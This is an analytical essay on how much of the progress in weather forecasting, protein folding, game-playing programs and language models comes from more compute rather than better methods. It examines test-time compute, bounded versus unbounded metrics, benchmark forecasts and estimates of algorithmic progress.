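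One protein-folding experiment kept the method fixed. The group behind Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers, ran its own program with different amounts of compute. Thompson and colleagues write that each tenfold increase improved performance by 3 percent on the hardest proteins, the type used for the main trend line. But their table gives a gain of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 points out of 100. Even if 3 points is correct, it is less than half of the 6.7 points found across systems. If 0.3 is correct, more than 95 percent of the slope across systems comes from something other than running the same program for longer.

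The difference is smaller in chess, where Stockfish 8 gained 174 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power in Hippke's test, about 70 percent of the historical slope. The study has no experiments for weather or oil exploration like those that ran old SAT and integer-programming solvers on new machines.

### The case for causation

Thompson and colleagues accept that their regressions alone can't establish cause, so they rely on experiments by the people who run these systems. If NOAA has to finish a forecast in one hour, for example, its staff can run a more detailed version of the model for two hours on the current computer and see whether the forecast improves. If it does, they have evidence for buying a computer twice as fast. NOAA uses such tests to help get its funding approved.

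The researchers also cite spending as evidence that more computing power helps. Organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, and spending rose even as computing became cheaper. If the extra power didn't help, they could have kept the same performance and saved the money. The researchers make an exception for chess after 1997, when the cost of the machines fell and programmers had less reason to check whether extra speed was worth paying for.

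In MIT News' *Q&A*, Neil Thompson says that NOAA's forecasts improved sharply when the agency installed a much bigger computer. This sudden jump is better evidence for the effect of computing power than a smooth trend, but a new machine usually comes with a new version of the model, which may explain some of the improvement. Thompson also says that users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to make use of 10 or 100 times more compute.

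These arguments make it very likely that compute helped, but they don't establish how much. Doubling the running time in a test measures the return to one doubling with one model, and the study doesn't report the results of such tests for weather. The historical slope also includes the effect of redesigning the models. A forecaster who expects that work to continue at the same pace can still use the slope, but it isn't a good guide to how today's program will perform on a larger computer or to what will happen when someone replaces the program.

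### Weather forecasts without the supercomputer

Weather forecasters have since replaced the program with machine-learned models. Instead of solving physical equations, these models learn from decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over a few hours, and they repeat that prediction to forecast ten days or more ahead.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading physics-based models, put its learned model, AIFS, into regular use in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20 percent on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's errors were 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics-based model's for most variables.

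Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the older NOAA records, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error of a five-day forecast by about 6 percent. At that rate, an improvement of 5 to 15 percent would have taken roughly 6 to 300 times the compute. The comparison with ECMWF is only a loose one, because NOAA's record covers only temperatures in the United States. But ECMWF got the improvement while using far less compute per forecast, so its new model departs sharply from the earlier trend.

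NOAA followed with a learned weather model in December 2025. According to TechSpot, the model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3 percent of the computing resources of the physics-based version. TechSpot notes that NOAA's estimates of the computing savings leave out the computing used to train the model.

Learned weather models also take modest compute to train. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, estimate that DeepMind's GraphCast, a learned model from 2023, took around 10^21 operations to train. On NOAA's line, a three-day error of 3.0 degrees corresponds to a computer that performs about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, that computer could do GraphCast's training in 12 days, although learned models can use less precise arithmetic, so the operations aren't strictly comparable.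 Subramanian and colleagues matched GraphCast's accuracy, and beat ECMWF's physics-based model, with a simpler network that took 6 × 10^19 operations to train, or about six hours on 32 graphics processors.

More training compute still improves these models, up to a point. Subramanian and colleagues trained networks of many sizes with budgets from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 operations, and the best result at each budget followed a smooth curve. To test whether the curve continued, they trained two larger networks with 5 and 37.5 times the largest budget. Both did worse than predicted, probably because of a shortage of past weather data, which faster chips can't fix. The training set covers 1979 to 2016, and the two larger runs went through it about 6 and 14 times. The biggest network began to memorise its examples, and measures to prevent this helped but didn't bring its results back to the curve.

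The slope also varies between model designs. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five well-known models trained on the same data. Ten times as much training data (counting repeated passes) cut the error measure by a factor of up to 3.2 for Microsoft's Aurora, but only about 2.3 for GraphCast. Aurora also used 37 percent of its chip's peak speed, while GraphCast used 1 percent, so even a perfect forecast of peak chip speeds would be a poor guide to how much training each model gets.

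Learned weather models still depend on physics-based models run on supercomputers. They train on a record of past weather that physics-based models reconstructed. Physics-based models also help estimate the current state of the atmosphere, from which ECMWF starts its learned forecasts. That dependence may weaken, since ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that works directly from observations.

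Learned models are also weaker in some of the situations that matter most. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) summarises a May 2026 paper in which ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat GraphCast and two other learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Records are by definition outside the range of the training data. Learned models do well on hurricanes, although these are also rare. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model made three-day forecasts as good as earlier two-day forecasts.

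According to NOAA's old trend line for temperature, making a four-day forecast as accurate as a three-day one took about 15 times the compute, or six to seven years of growth at the historical rate. If hurricane forecasts are similar, the new method delivered six to seven years of progress at once. Someone who predicted 2024 forecast accuracy from the size of the next supercomputer would have missed this gain, even if they understood the old relationship well.

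### Choosing what to measure

The straight lines for weather, proteins and oil also can't continue indefinitely, because their measures have limits. An error can't fall below zero, and a score or success rate can't exceed 100. The best protein predictions had reached 92 points by 2021, so at 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the line passes 100 after little more than one further tenfold increase. NOAA's three-day error would reach zero after nine more such increases, around 2067 at the historical rate, although the atmosphere is chaotic and nobody expects perfect forecasts. Elo ratings have no built-in limit.

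*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, published in July 2026, examines what this difference does to comparisons between developers with different budgets. Suppose that two developers start with the same compute, C, and that each year it grows by a factor of a for one and a larger factor of b for the other. If P(C) is the performance that compute C produces, the gap between them after t years is:

gap = P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C)

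If performance has an upper limit, both developers approach it and the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing, however much faster one budget grows. The paper calls such measures "meek". If performance is an Elo rating that rises by s points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap after t years is s × t × log10(b/a), where a and b are the factors by which the two budgets grow each year, so the gap keeps widening. The gap stays constant if the measure rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and it closes if the measure rises more slowly than that, even without an upper limit.

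In an invented example, two chess programs start level with a fixed opponent, and each gains 242 points per tenfold increase in compute. One program's compute grows 38 percent a year, the historical average for chess, and the other's grows 90 percent.

| Years | Rating gap between the programs | Slower program's score against the fixed opponent | Faster program's score against the fixed opponent | Difference in score |
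|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 169 | 73% | 87% | 15 points |
| 10 | 339 | 87% | 98% | 11 points |
| 20 | 678 | 98% | 99.96% | 2 points |
| 30 | 1,016 | 99.7% | 99.999% | 0.3 points |

The rating gap grows by the same amount every year, while the difference in score first rises and then almost disappears. Both columns describe the same games, but scores have a maximum and ratings don't. A forecaster who tracked only scores against the fixed opponent would conclude after 20 years that progress had stopped and that extra compute no longer mattered.

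Many measures with a limit can be converted into measures without one. For example, a program's accuracy can be replaced by the number of times its error rate has fallen tenfold, which makes going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy as large a step as going from 99 to 99.9 percent. For language models, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute, if errors follow the scaling laws for training.

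The right choice depends on what the forecast is for. A cheap phone is enough to beat the world champion. But if the two programs in the example play each other after 30 years, the faster one should score 99.7 percent of the points.

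## Test-time compute and forecasts for mathematics and coding tasks

Developers usually test language models on fixed sets of mathematics and coding problems and report the percentage solved, so scores cannot exceed 100%, whereas Elo ratings have no upper limit. Until 2024 they raised these scores mainly by spending more on training. They can now also let a model compute for longer on each problem, as chess programmers have always done.

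### Ways to spend more compute on an answer

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual approximations for the compute this takes. If a model has N parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), learns from D tokens and writes T tokens in an answer, then:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

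test-time compute ≈ 2 × N × T

The second formula leaves out the compute needed to look back over earlier text, so very long answers take more compute than it predicts. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations. A 10,000-token answer from that model would take 2 × 10^15, so three billion such answers would use as much compute as training. A user could therefore use a thousand times as much compute on one hard problem without noticeably changing total compute.

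The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to let the model reason at length before it answers. Each step can build on earlier ones, and the model can notice its own mistakes. Developers encourage this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to the same problem and training makes the better ones more likely. In the lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that wrote 16 solutions per question during this training. Its accuracy and the length of its answers rose together.

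A model can also write many separate solutions. If a checker can recognise a correct one, and each attempt succeeds with probability p independently of the others, then:

chance of success after n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.3 percent chance in 500. In practice, attempts often share the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

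Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer among the model's samples. Voting doesn't help much when the model is usually wrong in the same way. If it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6 to 50.3 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but Brown notes that the gains stop before 100 samples.

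Tree search combines longer reasoning with multiple attempts. The program starts several partial solutions, estimates which are promising and continues from those. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare this to AlphaGo's search, which uses policy and value networks.

Mathematics and coding tasks differ from Go mainly in how attempts are judged. A Go program can play any line to the end, and the rules determine who won. A model taking a mathematics exam has no answer key, and no rule scores a half-finished argument. Developers can train another network as a checker, but Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that these checkers are expensive and often overfit, which makes them unreliable on unfamiliar solutions. Coding is closer to a game because a model can run its code against tests, although code that passes the visible tests may fail hidden ones. Mathematicians can also write proofs in a formal language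 that software checks line by line.

Learning from self-play doesn't carry over easily to mathematics either. In Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown explains that self-play in a two-player zero-sum game leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Mathematics has no opponent, so there is no such strategy to aim for.

### The comparison from poker

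Brown built poker programs before he worked on language models. In 2015 his team's program Claudico lost to four leading professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. Two years later its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by 147 thousandths. Libratus recalculated its strategy during the later betting rounds of each hand.

Brown has said in talks that letting a poker program think for about 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. His 2026 lecture cites *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) for the measurements.

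The "model" in these experiments is a strategy worked out in advance. A complete strategy would be too large, so the program sorts similar hands into groups and plays every hand in a group the same way. A larger model has more groups. Brown and Sandholm measured how much a perfect opponent could win against each version, so lower numbers are better. They used three simplified forms of poker, two that end after the flop (the first three shared cards) and one that ends after the turn (the fourth shared card).

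| Game | 200 groups, no search | Most groups tested, no search | 200 groups with the best search | Increase in groups worth as much as search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 groups) | 9.6 | About 140 times |
| Large flop game | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 groups) | 49.1 | About 110 times |
| Turn game | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 groups) | 113.3 | Outside the tested range |

The last column is calculated from their results, on logarithmic scales. For the two flop games, the answer lies within the range they tested. In the turn game, using a hundred times as many groups closed only 59 percent of the gap that search closed, so the answer requires extending the line. This gives an increase of about 180,000 times, the same order of magnitude as Brown's figure.

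That extrapolation would require 36 million groups, but each betting sequence in the turn game has only 55 million situations to sort. Without grouping, a fully calculated strategy would lose nothing to a perfect opponent. The line must therefore drop faster somewhere before 55 million groups, so the true equivalent is probably smaller than 180,000. The figure of 100,000 may be roughly right for this game, but nobody measured it, and the equivalent in the other two games is about a thousandth of that.

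Extra search could also do harm. One method, which assumed that the opponent had followed the precalculated strategy up to that point, worked well in most of the tests but raised the possible loss from 41 to 397 in the large flop game with 30,000 groups. Longer search helped reliably only with methods that accounted for what the opponent might have done instead.

For language models, the measured benefit so far is much smaller. Latent Space's introduction to the interview treats test-time compute as equivalent to a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. But Epoch AI lists a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that early reasoning models gained about as much on MATH and a set of difficult science questions as they would have from ten times the training compute. That is still a large improvement for one change of method, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes it as comparable to the arrival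 of the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The estimate includes the effect of training models to reason, so it doesn't measure test-time compute alone, and it predates models that work for hours.

Neither figure is a constant exchange rate. Jones found a steady rate for Hex, but only for programs that already played it. Brown thinks that GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have gained almost nothing from longer reasoning. He also points out that if a model without web access doesn't know someone's date of birth, it can't work it out by thinking.

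### Measured curves

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both reinforcement learning compute and test-time compute. The compute axes had no numbers, so outsiders couldn't calculate the slopes. But OpenAI did publish scores for different numbers of samples, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero in January 2025.

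| Model | Method | One answer | Many answers | Points gained per tenfold increase in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Vote among 64 | 74% | 83% | 5 |
| o1 | Best of 1,000, chosen by a trained scorer | 74% | 93% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Vote among 64 | 71% | 87% | 9 |

The exam has 15 questions, so o1 gained fewer than three correct answers from a thousand times as many samples. These slopes can't continue for long, because both models were already close to 100 percent. They provide little information about harder tests, where a model may start near zero.

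Accuracy can rise linearly with the logarithm of compute even though the formula for repeated attempts is curved. Suppose that a test has as many problems with a success rate between 1 and 10 percent as between 0.1 and 1 percent, and so on for lower rates. Each tenfold increase in attempts then brings roughly the same number of new problems within reach, provided that a checker can recognise the solutions. The linear rise ends when the only problems left are ones the model can't solve at all. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the same relationship from a more detailed model in which a solution is a series of skills that the language model must apply correctly.

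These curves make a single score ambiguous. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown proposes that researchers publish performance as a function of compute. He says developers often use less than $100 of compute to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while a government could spend $10 million. Those five tenfold increases would add about 25 points to a score in the middle of the scale, even at o1's modest slope of 5 points per tenfold increase.

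A forecaster can also use the curve to look ahead, because running a model today with a thousand times the normal budget shows what the same model could do at the normal price once compute is a thousand times cheaper. If the compute that chips provide per dollar grows 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, that would take about 17 years. Prices for using models have fallen much faster. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost per unit of use fell 90 percent in 18 months, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take four and a half years. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, but he gives no measurement to support this.

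Long answers are limited by time as well as money. Many attempts can run in parallel, but Liu points out in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on Brown's lecture, that each step in a chain of reasoning has to wait for the one before. More chips don't shorten that wait much. Brown told Latent Space that if a model takes three weeks to answer, researchers need at least three weeks to test it before they can improve it. He called this the strongest case for expecting slow progress.

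### Forecasts and results

Two months after their argument about Go, Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

Both men had thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability Christiano had, so the result favours his view by a factor of two or more. Someone who had considered their views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about two-thirds. This is fairly weak evidence about whether AI progress comes in jumps.

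In a later forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AI to solve 14 percent of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. The best score was 33 percent.

| Forecast | Result | Role of compute in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021: below 8% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | No calculation given |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: above 16% for the same | Gold in July 2025 | No calculation given |
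| Expert panel: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hardest problems | 33% | Unclear, because the figure combines many people's judgments |

Informed people expected slower progress than occurred. None of their predictions was a hardware forecast, so the errors aren't evidence against forecasting from hardware trends.

Test-time compute would have been hard to include in a 2021 forecast because nobody had a general way to use it in language models. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview from February 2023, Brown called finding one "a big open question" and said it could bring huge gains. He knew from poker and Go how much search could help, but he expected the research to take a long time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told him that it might not be that hard. OpenAI released o1 nineteen months after the interview. As with Go before 2006, nobody could have predicted from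 hardware trends when the advance would come.

The fastest rise came on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 percent when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Some early answers may have been right but marked wrong. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could score on those, the 5 percent score would be roughly 9 percent counting only the sound problems, so the correction explains very little of the rise.

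### A hardware forecast for FrontierMath

A forecaster in July 2025 could have tried to predict the rise from training compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* derives a curve for this. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability e^(−L), where L is its average prediction error after training, and that a correct answer needs T correct tokens. Then:

accuracy = e^(−L × T)

L falls as a power of training compute. With the commonly used exponent of 0.154, a tenfold increase in compute cuts L by 30 percent. The table starts from 5 percent and applies this curve to the fourteen months until September 2026. The growth rates are Epoch AI's estimates for chips, training compute and software, and the calculation assumes they held over the period.

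| What grows | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of chips, at constant spending (49% a year) | 6% |
| Training compute (fivefold a year) | 11% |
| Training compute, with software improving tenfold a year | 23% |
| Training compute, with software improving fiftyfold a year | 33% |
| Reported result | 97.6% |

On this curve, going from 5 to 97.6 percent would have taken more than 10^13 times the training compute. Training compute grew far less than that, so the curve is probably wrong for this test, and the models probably also improved in some other way. The formula treats every token as an independent chance to fail, whereas a model that reasons can go back and correct itself. It also leaves out test-time compute and the training that teaches models to use it. Researchers have fitted S-shaped curves directly to benchmark scores, and these can be steeper, but a score of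 5 percent on 50 problems provides very little data to fit.

Training compute may not have grown at its usual rate either. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

Test-time compute also grew sharply over a similar period. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes and the Olympiad model for hours. Going from ten seconds to ten hours is a 3,600-fold increase, which would take about 20 years through improvements in price-performance alone. OpenAI did it in ten months by spending more on each problem. Time is only a rough measure of compute, since a faster or smaller model does a different amount of work per second, but better chips can explain little of an increase this fast.

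A model's results also vary between tasks in a way that a single compute figure can't explain. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the mathematics index with a record 170 points. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### Gains that depend on scale

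The effects of hardware and better methods are hard to separate, though better methods should explain a lot if hardware explains so little. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that new methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations responsible.

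They first removed recent improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. Estimates that multiply the gains from individual papers can therefore be far too high.

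They also ran the experiment that compared the two designs at different sizes, in which the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. They found a similar dependence on scale when they calculated the effect of a 2022 change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. The table extends these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models of 2023.

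| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements, which help about equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip).

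This resembles the finding that newer chess programs gain more from extra search. The usual accounting attributes the whole 352-fold gain to software, even though developers needed much larger training runs to get most of it. Researchers might not have noticed how good the Transformer was if they had run only small experiments.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency seems to improve 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the design's advantage over the Transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63 percent rate could predict years of software progress even though the design never changed.

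The weakest part of this work is the extrapolation. The largest test model had 29 million parameters, and the results for LSTMs stop about five orders of magnitude below the scale in the table. An advantage that doubles with each tenfold increase in compute grows 32-fold over five such increases, but an exponent 25 percent lower or higher would make that 13-fold or 76-fold. Epoch AI discusses an earlier version of the analysis, which gave a total of more than 20,000 at 10^23 operations. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning.

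Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks has contributed a great deal. Language models now learn from heavily filtered text and from examples written by other models. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. Some of this gain may come from compute that the comparison doesn't count. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute, but that 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

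### Hardware's share

Epoch AI's trend estimates suggest that hardware price-performance, which improves 49 percent a year, accounts for roughly 10 percent of the growth in effective training compute on a logarithmic scale, if compute grows fivefold a year and software improves tenfold, for a combined fiftyfold. The share is 17 percent with Ho's lowest figure for software improvement, twofold a year, and 7 percent with the highest, fiftyfold.

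These shares describe growth in effective compute and can't be applied directly to test scores. A 2022 Epoch AI study of image recognition did try to divide up the scores themselves, and attributed about 45 percent of progress to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to data. The study used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The same method gives hardware a 45 percent share for the SAT solvers, where its share was 20 or 70 percent depending on the order.

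An average of this kind still depends on how one counts the gains from scale-dependent methods. It also depends on the choice of target, as Christiano's two answers for chess did. Epoch AI found that estimates of algorithmic progress could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

As of early October, nobody appears to have published an estimate of the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. Hippke could run old and new chess programs with any amount of compute, but outsiders can't retrain Astra on a 2020 compute budget or give a 2020 method Astra's compute. They could still repeat part of the chess test with open models by training old and new designs on the same data at several scales, then varying the test-time compute of each. Gundlach and colleagues did the training part for very small models.
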